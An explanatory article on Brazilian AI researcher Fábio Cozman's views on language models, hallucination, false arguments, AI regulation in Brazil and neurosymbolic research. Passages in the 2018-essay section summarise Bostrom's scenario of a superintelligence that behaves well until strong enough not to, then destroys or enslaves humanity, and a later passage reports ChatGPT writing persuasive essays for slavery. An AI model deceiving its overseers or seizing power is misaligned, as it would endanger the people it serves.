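# Fábio Cozman on large language models, ChatGPT and existential risk from AI

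## Cozman's view of AI before ChatGPT

Fábio Gagliardi Cozman is a Brazilian engineer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. He is a full professor at the Polytechnic School of the University of São Paulo (USP) and has directed the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence, C4AI. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists asked him what such systems can do and what harm they might cause. In 2023, prominent researchers and company heads warned that AI could lead to human extinction, the gravest of the dangers known in the literature as existential risks. Cozman had written about both subjects before ChatGPT. In a 2018 essay he raised the idea of superintelligent machines wiping out humanity, but only to set it aside, and in a 2020 article he described how computers came to handle language without understanding it.

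### Career and C4AI

Cozman has a degree in electrical engineering (1989) and a master's in mechanical engineering (1991), both from USP, and a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University (1997), according to *Fabio Gagliardi Cozman*, a page published by the São Paulo state research agency, FAPESP. His research focuses on machine learning and the "representation of knowledge and uncertainty", and he has done editorial work for three journals in the field, including the *Artificial Intelligence Journal*, according to a profile at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG).

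Much of what Cozman later says about language models draws on these ideas about knowledge and uncertainty. A program that reasons about the world needs a way to represent beliefs and how certain they are. Cozman gives two examples in *O futuro da (pesquisa em) inteligência artificial* (2020): a chess player whose king falls has certainly lost, while a rise in unemployment will *probably* lower inflation. Logic suits the first example and probability theory the second, and some researchers design formal languages that can handle both. Cozman admits that "knowledge" is a loose word here, since in AI it often means whatever a particular agent believes, true or not.

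Cozman's centre, C4AI, had similar interests, including language technology. FAPESP, IBM and USP announced the start of its operations on 13 October 2020. Its opening themes included language tools for Brazilian Portuguese, health, the environment, food production and the future of work (Alisson, 2020, *Center for Artificial Intelligence supported by FAPESP, IBM and USP starts operating*). According to Swissnex, a Swiss science network, the centre has also worked on a conversational agent that answers questions about the "Blue Amazon", a vast region of the Atlantic.

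It is uncertain whether Cozman still runs the centre in 2026. C4AI's website lists him as director but is undated. The latest dated confirmation is from July 2024, when Calvi (2024) introduced him as director in *Innovations et défis de l'intelligence artificielle au Brésil*. FAPESP's *Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)* lists the grant as running from August 2020 to July 2025, and no source dated 2026 confirms who has led the centre since.

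### How a language model works

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network made of many simple arithmetic units joined in layers. Training on large amounts of text tunes it to take a stretch of text and return a probability for each symbol that might come next. Cozman and the computer scientist Anna Helena Reali Costa later illustrated this with the Portuguese fragment "o aluno entrou na" ("the student went into the"). The model spreads its probabilities over words such as "sala", "escola" and "enfermaria". The numbers below are invented for illustration.

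| Next word | Meaning | Made-up probability |
|---|---|---|
| sala | room | 0.55 |
| escola | school | 0.30 |
| enfermaria | infirmary | 0.02 |
| all other words together | | 0.13 |

To write a sentence, the program picks a word from this list, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is then the product of the steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | text) = P(w₁ | text) × P(w₂ | text, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | text, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

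If the model gives "de" a probability of 0.6 after "sala", and "aula" a probability of 0.9 after "sala de", then the continuation "sala de aula" ("classroom") has a probability of 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.30.

During training, the model predicts the next symbol of a real text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to make the symbol that actually follows slightly more probable. Repeating this over enough text teaches the network many patterns. In Portuguese, for example, "na" goes with feminine nouns, so a trained model gives the masculine "hospital" almost no probability after it, even though nobody programmed the rule. Fernando Osório, a USP computer scientist who coordinates C4AI's outreach, told Pesquisa FAPESP (2023) that the patterns in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, amount to "a mathematical description of the way we write texts and programming code".

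The program calculates probabilities from how people write, without checking what happened. Suppose the sentence is about a real student, Pedro, who is lying in the infirmary with a twisted ankle. The true continuation, "enfermaria", has a probability of 0.02, and "sala" is more than 27 times as likely, so the program will nearly always write a fluent, sensible, false sentence. If the text mentions the ankle earlier, a good model might raise "enfermaria" to 0.60, which partly explains why these systems are right as often as they are. But if Pedro in fact hobbled off to class, the extra context makes the prediction worse.

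Researchers call it a hallucination when a language model presents a false statement as fact. The word was also used in machine translation, for output that didn't correspond to the input. *Invernos e Verões da Inteligência Artificial*, an undated set of slides by Cozman, includes an example. The input is a German sentence about the singer Sufjan Stevens sitting on a stage in Cologne, with a stray "g" attached to its first word. One English output is clumsy but recognisable, and the other reads "EPEFA is the first year of the year."

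Symbolic AI methods would handle the Pedro example quite differently, because they represent knowledge explicitly, often in logic, and reason over it by rules. Such a program might store the fact that Pedro is in the infirmary and the rule that nobody in the infirmary is in the classroom, then derive that Pedro is not in the classroom. Anyone can check each step. However, somebody has to supply the facts and rules, the search through possible solutions can be slow, and a wrong fact can lead to a wrong answer even if every step of the reasoning is valid.

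### Translation without understanding: the 2020 article

Cozman's article appeared in the university's journal *Revista USP* on 19 March 2020, when few people outside the field had heard of language models. In it, he divides AI research into subareas and then considers which directions look promising. His main example is machine translation.

Cozman supposes that a human translator reads the Portuguese text, builds some mental model of what it is about and chooses English words to fit. Until about 1995, researchers tried to make computers do something similar: parse the sentence, work out its meaning, then translate it. They then found a cruder method that worked better. They collected an immense number of texts already translated from Portuguese into English and built a function that produces English words from Portuguese ones. The function follows statistical patterns between the two languages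 without understanding the text. Cozman found its success surprising: "how intelligent one can seem without a semantic understanding of the tasks!"

In the exclamation, the article acknowledges that the statistical method beat the approach closer to Cozman's own specialism, but does not credit the winner with "understanding". It assumes, without arguing the point, that following patterns and grasping meaning are different things. This distinction was easy to accept for the translation systems of the time, but became disputed once models could answer questions about what they had translated.

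Cozman's other reservation was that computers in 2020 were limited to "the learning of particular tasks", mostly from large databases. The article therefore calls machine learning *aprendizado de máquina* rather than *aprendizagem de máquina*, although Portuguese allows both. In Cozman's usage, *aprendizagem* is learning in the fuller sense, which computers did not yet do. Cozman joked that people might one day discuss how to teach adolescent machines, but said that day was not near. The article's best example of a particular task is object recognition on ImageNet, a standard collection of images. Accuracy there rose from under 75% in 2011 to about 97%, above the human figure of roughly 95%, but a network can label pictures better than people and still be unable to do anything else.

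Cozman's main prediction in the article is that AI will reach a new level of capability only by integrating machine learning with decision-making (searching among options, planning a sequence of actions) and with knowledge representation. He considers better machine learning necessary too, and lists what it lacks: robustness, so that small changes in the input do not cause disasters; a better understanding of how deep networks work and fail; and results whose reasons a user can follow. With integration, a planning system should learn from written instructions as well as experience, and a question-answering system should be able to draw on centuries of science. Cozman writes that more and more data does not *efficiently* replace everything humanity already knows.

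The forecast was also a research programme. C4AI says, in nearly the same words, that it rests on the belief that "the next level of AI performance" needs this same combination. Cozman, who would become the centre's director, had reasons to hope the forecast was right.

The claim about particular tasks soon became outdated. GPT-3, which appeared within months of the article, was trained only to predict text, yet it could write on any subject in any style, as Pesquisa FAPESP later reported. Cozman's wording still holds if next-word prediction counts as a particular task, but then it no longer rules much out. In the 2024 interview with Calvi's magazine, Cozman doubted that anyone would have predicted such success for models built this way.

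The forecast about integration is harder to judge because the article gives no criterion for reaching the "next level". If fluent, general-purpose use of language counts, the forecast was wrong, since the field got there mainly by scaling up learning. If the forecast was about sophisticated reasoning, Cozman still defended it in 2024, though on a longer timescale. In *O futuro da pesquisa em inteligência artificial*, Costa and Cozman (2024) place the combination of symbolic and data-based methods in a "more distant future".

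### Utopias and dystopias, 2018 and 2020

The 2020 article refers readers to an earlier essay for the hopes and fears about AI: Cozman's *Inteligência Artificial* (2018), subtitled "a utopia, a dystopia", published in a digital journal of the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo. In it, Cozman sorts opinions into models of the future. He reasons that even an unlikely utopia gives people a goal, and even a far-fetched dystopia shows them what to avoid.

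The essay begins with the worst futures. In one, machines turn on people through malfunction or malice, as in the *Terminator* films. In the other, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), computers improve exponentially, far surpass human beings, and come to regard them as useless and annoying, like a swarm of mosquitoes. Such a system might destroy humanity for strictly rational reasons, such as to avoid sharing energy, or keep the survivors in a servitude they do not notice.

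Cozman says these scenarios deserve attention but declines to discuss them in depth. He considers them closer to "thought experiments about human society" than to real possibilities, because the AI then under development could not plan on a global scale, negotiate with any sophistication or take over physical equipment able to harm large populations. This was a description of the systems of 2018, and it stops being reassuring once systems acquire those abilities. But Cozman puts the catastrophes second because subtler dystopias would very probably arrive before any catastrophe could, so he thinks those are the ones worth understanding. He says explicitly that the improbability of the catastrophes is not his reason.

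I would call this claim the crux of the essay if Cozman argued for it, but he gives it one sentence. If catastrophe would come only after lost privacy, opaque decisions and human dependence on machines, then work on those problems is also work against extinction, and there is little need to choose between them. Bostrom's book allows for a different sequence, in which a machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or hours, or behaves well until it is strong enough not to. Society might then get no intermediate dystopia to learn from. Cozman's "very probably" leaves room for this possibility, but he doesn't examine it.

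Apart from extinction, the fearful view of AI still includes many concerns. The 2020 article restates this view in a sentence or two and omits some of them.

| Danger | 2018 essay | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Machines use confidential data without permission | Listed |
| Bad automatic decisions | Discrimination, for example in courts that rely on biased data | Losses from incorrect decisions |
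| Decisions nobody can explain | People become cogs, and democratic debate suffers | Appears only as a research problem |
| Human relationships | Deep ones become rare or impossible | Listed |
| Machine failure | Misfired missiles, air crashes, even a war or an epidemic | Appears only as a research problem |
| Malicious attackers | A society run by machines is more vulnerable to them | Absent |
| Work | Endless obsolescence, concentrated income, loss of the best jobs | Effects on the labour market |
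| Extinction or servitude | Described, then set aside | Absent |

Cozman includes machine failure among the "subtler" dystopias, which is odd because a chain of malfunctions could lead to a war or an epidemic that kills on an enormous scale, with no superintelligence involved. He treats this as an ordinary extension of faults that people already tolerate. He is also less alarmed about work than his list suggests. In his view, retraining a workforce is not a dystopia, even at high cost, but he sees a problem if the upheaval never ends, or if a small group owns the machines while everyone else competes with them.

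The "Great Utopia of Artificial Intelligence", whose Portuguese initials spell *guia* ("guide"), contrasts with all this. In it, machines do the repetitive work, doctors see only new cases and patients who need a person, and citizens debate how to regulate society. Cozman thinks this is too idealised and offers a "realistic" version for a country like Brazil. In that version, productivity rises, laws control the threats to privacy and fairness, programmers encode the simpler ethical rules, and machines still fail, but much less often than people. Whether to pay a minimum income to those left without work remains an open question.

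The matching "realistic dystopia" is more about Brazil than about machines. In it, professional lobbies and clumsy laws block the technology, and the country ends up importing it. Cozman suggests that if doctors' associations banned automatic analysis of X-rays, patients without access to a doctor would soon send their images abroad. Meanwhile inequality grows, and an inefficient, opaque government taxes heavily to prevent collapse. The 2020 article repeats the worry about excessive control and the hope that machines will free people from tedious work.

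In 2018 and 2020, Cozman worried about the decisions automatic systems would make. He showed little concern about what they would say, and neither text mentions machines that write convincing falsehoods.

No interview with Cozman from the months of 2022 before ChatGPT's release has come to light, though the Brazilian press may well have published one. In June of that year, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and newspapers took up the question of whether such systems have minds. Cozman's reaction at the time is unknown, so an interview from that period would be useful.

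## ChatGPT in 2023: misinformation, bias and work

Cozman's first known public appearance to discuss ChatGPT was a talk on 21 March 2023, almost four months after its release. C4AI's *Events History* lists the talk as "Conversational agents, language models, chatbots". It was probably part of an open online discussion of ChatGPT and education that C4AI and USP's Institute of Advanced Studies held the same day. A notice of that event, STEP's *ChatGPT* (2023), describes ChatGPT as a tool that writes convincing texts of doubtful validity, but names no speakers. No recording or report of the talk has turned up, so what Cozman said is unknown.

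His arguments are easier to follow in *Pay attention* (Cozman and Neri, 2023), an article that he and Hugo Neri, also of USP, submitted to a journal in July. They compare transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, to a new apex predator, and the old problems of language processing to its prey. One such problem is the Winograd schema, a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", readers know that "it" is the trophy. RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained by filling in missing words, had reached 90.1% accuracy on a standard set of these sentences. Cozman and Neri tested OpenAI's far larger models themselves and got 67% for GPT-3 and 85.2% for GPT-4. They conclude that the fill-in-the-blank training matters more than size. The comparison is too uneven to show this, because RoBERTa had also been trained on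 more than 40,000 similar puzzles, and they mention no such training for the GPT models.

Cozman and Neri explain why these models state falsehoods by drawing on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a sentence can be true within a story but false in the world. Training text includes both history and novels, and nothing in the model separates them. If a user asks about a historical event, the answer may blend the record with a novel set in the same period. A model trained on both medical textbooks and science fiction might give harmful medical advice. Cozman and Neri suggest better training data and a fact-checking step, but they consider a complete cure a "formidable (if not impossible) challenge". The mixture of fact and fiction explains only part of the problem, though, since the sentence that put Pedro in the classroom when he was in the infirmary would be wrong even if the model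 had been trained without novels.

### False arguments

A fact-checking step should catch errors like the ones Fernando Osório collected in March 2023, which are outrageous but easy to disprove with a phone call. Pacheco (2023), in *Inteligências Artificiais entram em campo contra (e a favor) da desinformação*, a report of 10 November in USP's newspaper, describes how a colleague of Osório's read in a ChatGPT answer that she had died in a car crash, on a road that does not exist. Osório then got the program to say that other colleagues had died and, with more effort, that he had too. He talked about deaths before asking for his biography, which made a fatal ending a likely continuation of the text.

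Cozman told Pacheco that such false information is only a small, visible part of a larger problem. Pacheco paraphrases him as saying that a much deeper obstacle is the false argument, a persuasive text that leads to an invalid conclusion, sometimes from true facts.

Suppose a chatbot argues that a new mayor has made a town safer. It says that robberies fell by a fifth after the election, the mayor hired more police, and residents feel safer. These three claims may all be true, but the conclusion does not follow if robberies fell just as much in every neighbouring town. Checking the text line by line would not reveal this, because the text leaves out the other towns, and a reader would have to think of them before looking them up.

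Pacheco's example of the problem comes from Victor Hugo Nascimento Rocha, then Cozman's doctoral student. Rocha had challenged ChatGPT to convince him of absurd claims, including that enslaving human beings was justifiable, and received very well-crafted answers. He said the premises were "all false", but the way the text fitted them together "was very convincing". The anecdote comes without a transcript, a model version or a number of attempts. It is also easier to deal with than Cozman's hardest case, because a fact-checker could catch the false premises.

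Rocha was developing an AI system to detect false arguments and needed examples to train it. Rocha, Silveira and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to generate them in *Assessing Good, Bad and Ugly Arguments Generated by ChatGPT*. The paper has five authors, including Cozman, and first appeared in conference proceedings in 2023. The team chose 84 false or self-contradictory themes, such as why Miles Davis was a major inspiration for Mozart, who died more than a century before Davis was born. For each theme, ChatGPT wrote one essay as a student in an exam and a second as a professor correcting the first.

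A hired annotator graded the 168 essays on coherence, truth and other criteria, and the team used the grades to sort them into three groups. "Good" essays argue well for something true, "Bad" essays argue poorly for anything, true or false, and "Ugly" essays argue well for something false. The team considers Ugly essays particularly dangerous, and 37 of the essays (22%) were Ugly. That share is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT misleads ordinary users, because the team picked impossible themes and adjusted the prompts by trial and error until they got the results they wanted.

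The best detector, a version of RoBERTa trained on most of the essays, scored 56.25% on the test set. That set held only a tenth of the collection, so the detector probably labelled nine of sixteen essays correctly. A program that always answered "Bad" would score about 48%. The gap is wider on macro F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. The detector scored 54.97% on that measure, and the program would score about 22%. The detector had learned something, but it was too unreliable to protect readers. Rocha and colleagues attribute the result partly to the detector's lack of up-to-date facts to check claims against.

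Their next system, described in *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation* (Rocha, Cozman and Villata, 2026), does not rely on facts. It assesses only whether a text supports its main points and answers the objections it raises. The program identifies the claims and the links between them, scores the individual arguments, and then uses probabilistic logic to calculate how likely it is that the whole text is coherent. This is a small example of the combination of machine learning and explicit reasoning that Cozman called for in 2020.

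For one set of student essays, the authors derive the correct answers from scores that human annotators had given. When an objection is stronger than the reply to it, the formula is:

P = support − objection + reply

In the paper's example, an essay scores 93 out of 100 for support. It contains an objection worth 80 and a reply to it worth 40, so P = 93 − 80 + 40 = 53. The essay counts as Good if the pass mark is 50 and Bad if it is 70.

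This calculation does not depend on truth. The test of the system on ChatGPT's essays used a revised version of the earlier collection, with every Ugly essay relabelled as Good.

| Original label | Essays in the first version | Essays in the revised version | Label in the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 40 | Good |
| Ugly | 37 | 37 | Good |
| Bad | 81 | 95 | Bad |

Of the 77 essays that the system is now supposed to approve, 37 defend something false. Rocha and colleagues report that their measure agrees well with human judgements of quality, which is a reasonable aim for grading essays. To guard against misinformation, the system would also need a fact-checker. The fact-checker might stop the defence of slavery, but the essay about the mayor could pass both tests because it doesn't mention the missing towns.

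In November 2023, Cozman told Pacheco that false facts and arguments become "an important concern" as people replace Google with ChatGPT, but that he would not "abandon the technology and throw away the computer". His remedy, which did not depend on a detector, was for society to be ready to understand what it receives and have the tools to analyse it "within what is possible", which is a large qualification. He did not specify the tools.

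### Brazil's democracy

On 20 November 2023, ten days after Pacheco's report, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a calmer comment that Cozman co-wrote, *This hot AI summer will impact Brazil’s democracy* (de Oliveira, Cozman and Veiga, 2023). It summarises Brazil's debate on the use and regulation of AI, advocates for "balance" in the discussion of AI and fake news, and cautions against "preemptive AI regulation". The wording may not be Cozman's own, but the caution fits the fear in his 2018 essay that clumsy laws would block the technology and leave Brazil importing it.

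Others at C4AI emphasised different issues. Juliano Maranhão, a law professor and associate researcher at the centre, had told Pacheco that Brazil still lacked specific rules for AI, especially on liability for the damage that automated systems cause. De Oliveira and colleagues thank IBM, one of C4AI's funders, for its support and declare no competing interests. IBM sells AI and has a stake in how governments regulate it, but there is no sign that the company influenced the comment.

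Brazil's 2024 local elections gave some support to the call for balance. *AI and Information Integrity* (2025), an International IDEA policy paper with case studies from Brazil and Mexico, reports serious harm to some people, especially women and LGBTQIA+ candidates, whom attackers targeted with degrading and non-consensual content. But it found that the overall use of generative AI in elections "remains limited". The Brazilian Report, a news outlet, also concluded that AI had been less disruptive than many people feared, citing a Getulio Vargas Foundation study.

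Before the vote, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court had banned deepfakes, threatened to disqualify candidates who used them, and required campaigns to disclose AI-made advertising. We can't tell from the 2024 results alone whether the fears were exaggerated or the rules worked, so it would be a mistake to count those results as evidence against early regulation.

They may not apply to the October 2026 general election either. Before the vote, Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation* described it as the first in which ordinary Brazilians would use cheap, convincing generative tools on a massive scale. The Senate had approved a general AI law in late 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not yet considered it. No known study measures AI content in the 2026 campaign.

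Counts of deepfakes would miss much of what worried Cozman, because a false argument in plain text shows no visible sign that a machine wrote it. People can also mislead without AI. Fact-checking experts cited by Pacheco said that AI was a minor source of disinformation in the first weeks of the Israel–Hamas war, and that the main source was real images presented out of context. Those images work much like the false arguments that worried Cozman, since the photograph is genuine but the conclusion is wrong.

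### Privacy, work and bias

Two days after the comment appeared, Cozman discussed a wider set of risks on Rádio USP, the university's radio station, in an interview prompted by the Brazilian Academy of Sciences' recommendations on AI. Jornal da USP's *A sociedade precisa se preparar para usar a IA como uma revolução* (2023) mostly paraphrases the interview. According to this summary, Cozman said it was not yet known whether AI tools might intrude on private data, make decisions without telling anyone, or offer inaccurate medical analyses on their own. This is oddly tentative for someone who in 2018 had already described the use of confidential data without permission and discriminatory decisions in court, though the hesitation may be the reporter's.

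Cozman was more careful about work than many commentators were in 2023. According to the summary, he said that excessive automation "can affect" many kinds of workers, but the summary includes no prediction of job losses and no numbers. He is quoted directly as saying that society must prepare to "better educate those who don't know and retrain those who need it". That matches his 2018 essay, but the summary doesn't include the essay's harder questions about endless retraining and who owns the machines.

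Cozman says that most countries use the same basic tools. He considers some of the language programs excellent, but complains that those made abroad lack Brazilian accents and ignore indigenous dialects. He wants Brazil to train people who can adapt such tools to the country's "reality and culture". He puts Brazil between about 15th and 20th in the world for academic output in AI, a few places lower than before, and argues for more investment.

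Cozman's remark about accents is the closest he comes to discussing bias in these interviews. A gap in coverage can lead to unfair treatment. For example, if a clinic's telephone system understands São Paulo speech better than rural speech from the north-east, some patients will get worse service even though nobody intended it. But Cozman presents the gap as a reason to adapt the tools and does not mention discrimination. Cozman and Neri make a similar technical point when they warn that a model may misrepresent words and concepts that are rare in its training data.

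Pacheco's report discusses bias but doesn't quote Cozman on it. Its example is a set of 195 AI-generated Barbie dolls, one for each country. Several of the Asian dolls had pale skin, and the South Sudan doll carried a gun. No known 2023 statement by Cozman addresses whether ChatGPT treats groups of people unfairly. His 2026 paper with Rocha and Villata mentions in passing, while describing other researchers' work, that language models often reflect "negative social biases".

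## What language models can and cannot do: Cozman's arguments since 2024

In 2023, Cozman spoke mainly about how chatbots might affect the people who rely on them. He turned to the technology itself in an article that he and Anna Helena Reali Costa published in *Revista USP* on 5 June 2024, according to the journal's record for Cozman. The article explains why language models succeeded, where they fail and what might come after them.

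### Neats and scruffies

Costa and Cozman tell the history of AI through an old distinction between "neats" and "scruffies". Neats want systems they can analyse formally, which might apply the axioms of logic exactly, or calculate probabilities and compare the expected value of their options. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two roads. The first takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes otherwise, and the second always takes 20. The expected time on the first road is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 minutes, so the robot takes it, and anyone who accepts the numbers can verify the choice.

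Scruffies combine whatever ideas and techniques work, often to imitate what people do. Costa and Cozman suggest calling the two camps *empertigados* (roughly, "stiff") and *desgrenhados* ("dishevelled") in Portuguese.

For decades, AI researchers mostly wrote problems in formal languages and searched for solutions with general algorithms. Over the past twenty years, the field has moved towards finding patterns in enormous databases. Costa and Cozman cite a 2009 article by Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, "The unreasonable effectiveness of data", which argued that copying such patterns could reproduce apparently intelligent behaviour surprisingly well. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, took off in 2012 after one of these networks won an image-recognition competition. Transformers followed in 2017, and large language models soon after.

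Costa and Cozman call this an "extraordinary victory" for the scruffies because hardly anyone can analyse the winning systems formally. An engineer can explain the robot's choice by pointing to the sum, but could print every multiplication inside a neural network and still not know, in any useful sense, why it gave one answer instead of another.

### Strengths, errors and energy

In the article, Costa and Cozman describe LLMs as "astonishingly proficient" at some tasks, such as summarising a text, correcting its grammar, adapting its tone to an audience and translating it. With suitably prepared input, some can imitate fairly sophisticated patterns of reasoning. They find this remarkable because the underlying principle, producing likely symbols, is so simple. They add that this principle is very different from how people imagine human intelligence works.

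They say that hallucinations occur when a model lacks the contextual understanding that a question requires, and also because an LLM cannot check whether information is correct. The first explanation is too narrow, because in a case like Pedro's the model may understand the question but lack the fact. The second explanation covers that case.

They also note that a model may give conflicting answers to the same question. The made-up probabilities for "o aluno entrou na" show how. If the program picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, two runs will choose different words about 60% of the time. The difference hardly matters when the words are "room" and "school", but it would if they were two doses of a medicine.

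Costa and Cozman list several remedies that researchers were exploring:

- collecting more data and selecting it more carefully
- measuring the model's uncertainty as it generates words
- estimating the probabilities of words more accurately

Measuring uncertainty would help when the probabilities are spread over many answers, since the program could warn the user or decline to answer. It would not catch a falsehood that the model assigns a probability of 0.99. Better probability estimates have a similar limit, since they still reflect what people usually write.

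Using more data to reduce hallucinations also requires more computing, which could increase energy use unless the models become more efficient. The article says that building an LLM can take an extremely large amount of energy and that using one also harms the environment. It gives no figures and says that researchers still need a better account of other environmental effects, such as water use.

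### What Costa and Cozman expected next

Costa and Cozman expected more efficient models in the near future, along with stronger guarantees that a model's statements are true and better links to auxiliary programs, such as ones that solve mathematical problems. A language model asked to multiply 4,817 by 3,926 may give a plausible but wrong answer. If it uses a calculator, it will get the correct answer, 18,911,542, unless it enters the wrong numbers.

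Above all, the two authors expected intense research on preventing hallucinations, which they thought would lead to the long-awaited assistants that advise people "without absurd ramblings". They set no date or error rate, so it is hard to say when the forecast would have come true.

They were less certain about what would happen later. They expected companies to build gigantic models, but called it "an open question" whether these would show deeper intelligence. LLMs might instead improve in other ways, such as energy use, without reaching a new level of reasoning. In that case, researchers might find new network designs that learn to reason from texts and examples, combine several models that settle on an answer together as groups of people do, or return to explicit logical rules.

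Symbolic methods could come back if LLMs become specialised components of larger systems that also include logic-based programs. They could also merge more closely with LLMs, in what researchers call neurosymbolic AI. Costa and Cozman think symbolic methods will always have a place, because people expect machines to outperform humans. They write that we expect a car to go faster than a person, and an AI to draw logical inferences more reliably than a person does.

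This is a good argument for reliability but a weaker one for explicit logic, because a neural network that made fewer logical errors than people would meet the expectation too. The forecast is also hard to refute, since the authors allow that the space left for symbolic methods may be "small and hidden" or take up most of the field.

### World models and logical reasoning

Cozman took a firmer position a month later, in the interview that Calvi published in the French magazine *ActuIA* on 11 July 2024. The conversation took place in Portuguese and appeared in French, so the English here is a translation of a translation. The interviewer, Jean-Pierre Briot, asked about connecting language models to reasoning programs and to the physical world, for example through robots, and how long this might take.

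Cozman called the models impressive and their success unforeseen. The 2009 article on data had anticipated part of that success, but finding general patterns in data is far from building a program that can hold a conversation. He then said that the models often make mistakes and offer "no guarantee of correctness".

These are separate complaints. A model that is right 99.9% of the time still gives its user no way to tell which answers are wrong. Better training can reduce errors without providing a guarantee.

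Cozman believed that computers would need to develop internal models of the world and reason with them to achieve "a more refined intelligence". A world model for the Pedro example might represent the infirmary and the classroom as separate places, with a boy who can be in only one of them at a time. The computer could then work out what would follow if his ankle healed by noon, even if no text had described that situation.

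Cozman thought that language models would help to build such world models, but that they did not seem "sufficient for sophisticated reasoning". He thought machine learning would also need techniques for representing knowledge and reasoning logically. He was claiming both that sophisticated reasoning needs a world model and that training on language alone cannot provide enough of one. He did not say why a large enough language model could not learn the rest from text.

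Cozman expected the field to be able to emphasise knowledge and logic "in a few years", once language models no longer took up almost all its attention. That sounds sooner than the "more distant future" of the *Revista USP* article, but he may have meant only that researchers would start working on the problem by then.

### The "big challenge"

Twelve USP researchers turned these concerns into a research programme, which they presented in *A big challenge* (Cozman, Peres and colleagues, 2024) at a Brazilian seminar on the major challenges in computing. The paper's date is slightly uncertain because the university library gives 2024, while KEML's *Publicações* (2024), a USP research group's list of papers, places it under 2025.

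According to Cozman and colleagues, researchers know that LLMs hallucinate, but not exactly when or how, or how to keep the errors within a chosen limit. The failures also look strange to people, because a model may answer the hard questions in an exam correctly and miss the easy ones. A teacher who sees a student solve the hardest problems can usually assume that the student knows the basics, but that assumption is unsafe with an LLM.

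The authors want tools that make models insensitive to irrelevant details, resistant to unexpected failures and easier to control. They begin with mathematics because they think controlling a system requires understanding it. They also consider retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up information in an external database before answering. Researchers have extended this method so that the model writes out its reasoning steps and a separate program handles those that need formal reasoning.

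This is one of several ways to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. The paper describes four, and the table illustrates each with an invented example about Pedro.

| Design | How it might deal with Pedro |
|---|---|
| A neural network calls a symbolic program | The LLM asks a logic program whether Pedro can be in the classroom before it answers |
| A symbolic program calls a neural network | The logic program asks the LLM to turn a nurse's note into a fact, then reasons from that fact |
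| Rules help to build the network | Training penalises the network whenever it places Pedro in two rooms at once |
| Rules become part of the network's numerical space | The rule limits how the numbers that represent Pedro and the rooms can combine |

Each design still depends on correct facts. Cozman and colleagues acknowledge that strict controls can also make a model slower, less flexible and less creative, and that the right balance depends on how the model is used. They say current retrieval systems are "still far from guaranteeing specific levels of performance".

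They also want smaller models that use less energy, but warn that the usual ways of shrinking a model make it even more opaque and add no guarantees. Verification, which means proving that a system meets a requirement, is even harder. Few formal methods exist for neural networks, and they generally do not work at large scale, partly because there are so many possible inputs. If each word in a 20-word question has one synonym, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, ways to ask it, and testing a few hundred of them proves nothing about the rest.

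The authors would accept guarantees "of statistical nature", which are more achievable. Suppose a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without an error. A model that failed on one in every thousand questions would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the tester can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. This holds only for questions drawn in the same way as the test, so it offers little protection when users ask about something else.

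Cozman and colleagues propose two standards of success. The theoretical standard is that researchers can analyse and build LLMs to meet stated requirements. The empirical standard is that models reach a set level on benchmarks and meet the needs of the places that use them. Either could be met without the other, since a company's successful model might be one that nobody understands, and researchers might only meet the theoretical standard with a model too small to be useful.

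One requirement they suggest is that a system should never change its answer when someone asks the same question in another language. This is useful and easy to state, but a model that gave the same wrong answer in Portuguese and English would satisfy it, so they also call for better measures of meaning. The paper's test cases include detecting false arguments in public debate, the problem Cozman had raised with Pacheco in 2023. They set no deadline or pass mark, and say that agreement on how to evaluate LLMs would itself be "a tangible victory".

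### Brazilian models and later papers

In 2023, Cozman wanted Brazil to train people who could adapt language tools from abroad. In the paper, he and his colleagues go further and call for "locally designed, controlled, and trusted solutions". They argue that foreign models often fit Brazil's language, laws and public services poorly, and that domestic research would reduce dependence on opaque foreign platforms. Twelve people signed the paper, so the change in emphasis may not be Cozman's own.

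Independence is difficult to achieve in practice. A seminar in Brasília in June 2025 discussed several models for Brazilian Portuguese, including Carcará, from the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC). According to LNCC's *Brazil Debates the Future of Portuguese-Language Artificial Intelligence at Seminar* (2025), Carcará topped a Portuguese performance list with 81%, but it uses DeepSeek v3, a model that a Chinese company had already trained. Running such a model in Brazil can keep sensitive data in the country, but the model's original training remains just as opaque.

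Cozman's group has taken on narrower projects. KEML lists a 2025 paper by Cozman and seven others that presents collections of texts, datasets and language models on Brazilian ocean law. Another paper tests how well question-answering systems handle typing mistakes. Both fit the "big challenge", the first because its subject is local and the second because a misplaced letter is an irrelevant detail.

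In the 2025 paper *Methodological and Educational Foundations for Information Systems*, Peres, Fantinato, Cozman and three co-authors write that large generative models can produce "high-quality content", including arguments. They add that the growing use of these models poses both practical problems and problems about knowledge.

None of this shows that Cozman changed his mind about what language models can do. A limited search found no interviews or talks of his from 2025 or 2026. He also has no known statement about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, or reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. The closest is a remark in the "big challenge" paper that LLMs are "relatively weak when faced with long reasoning chains".

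### The test of AI mathematics

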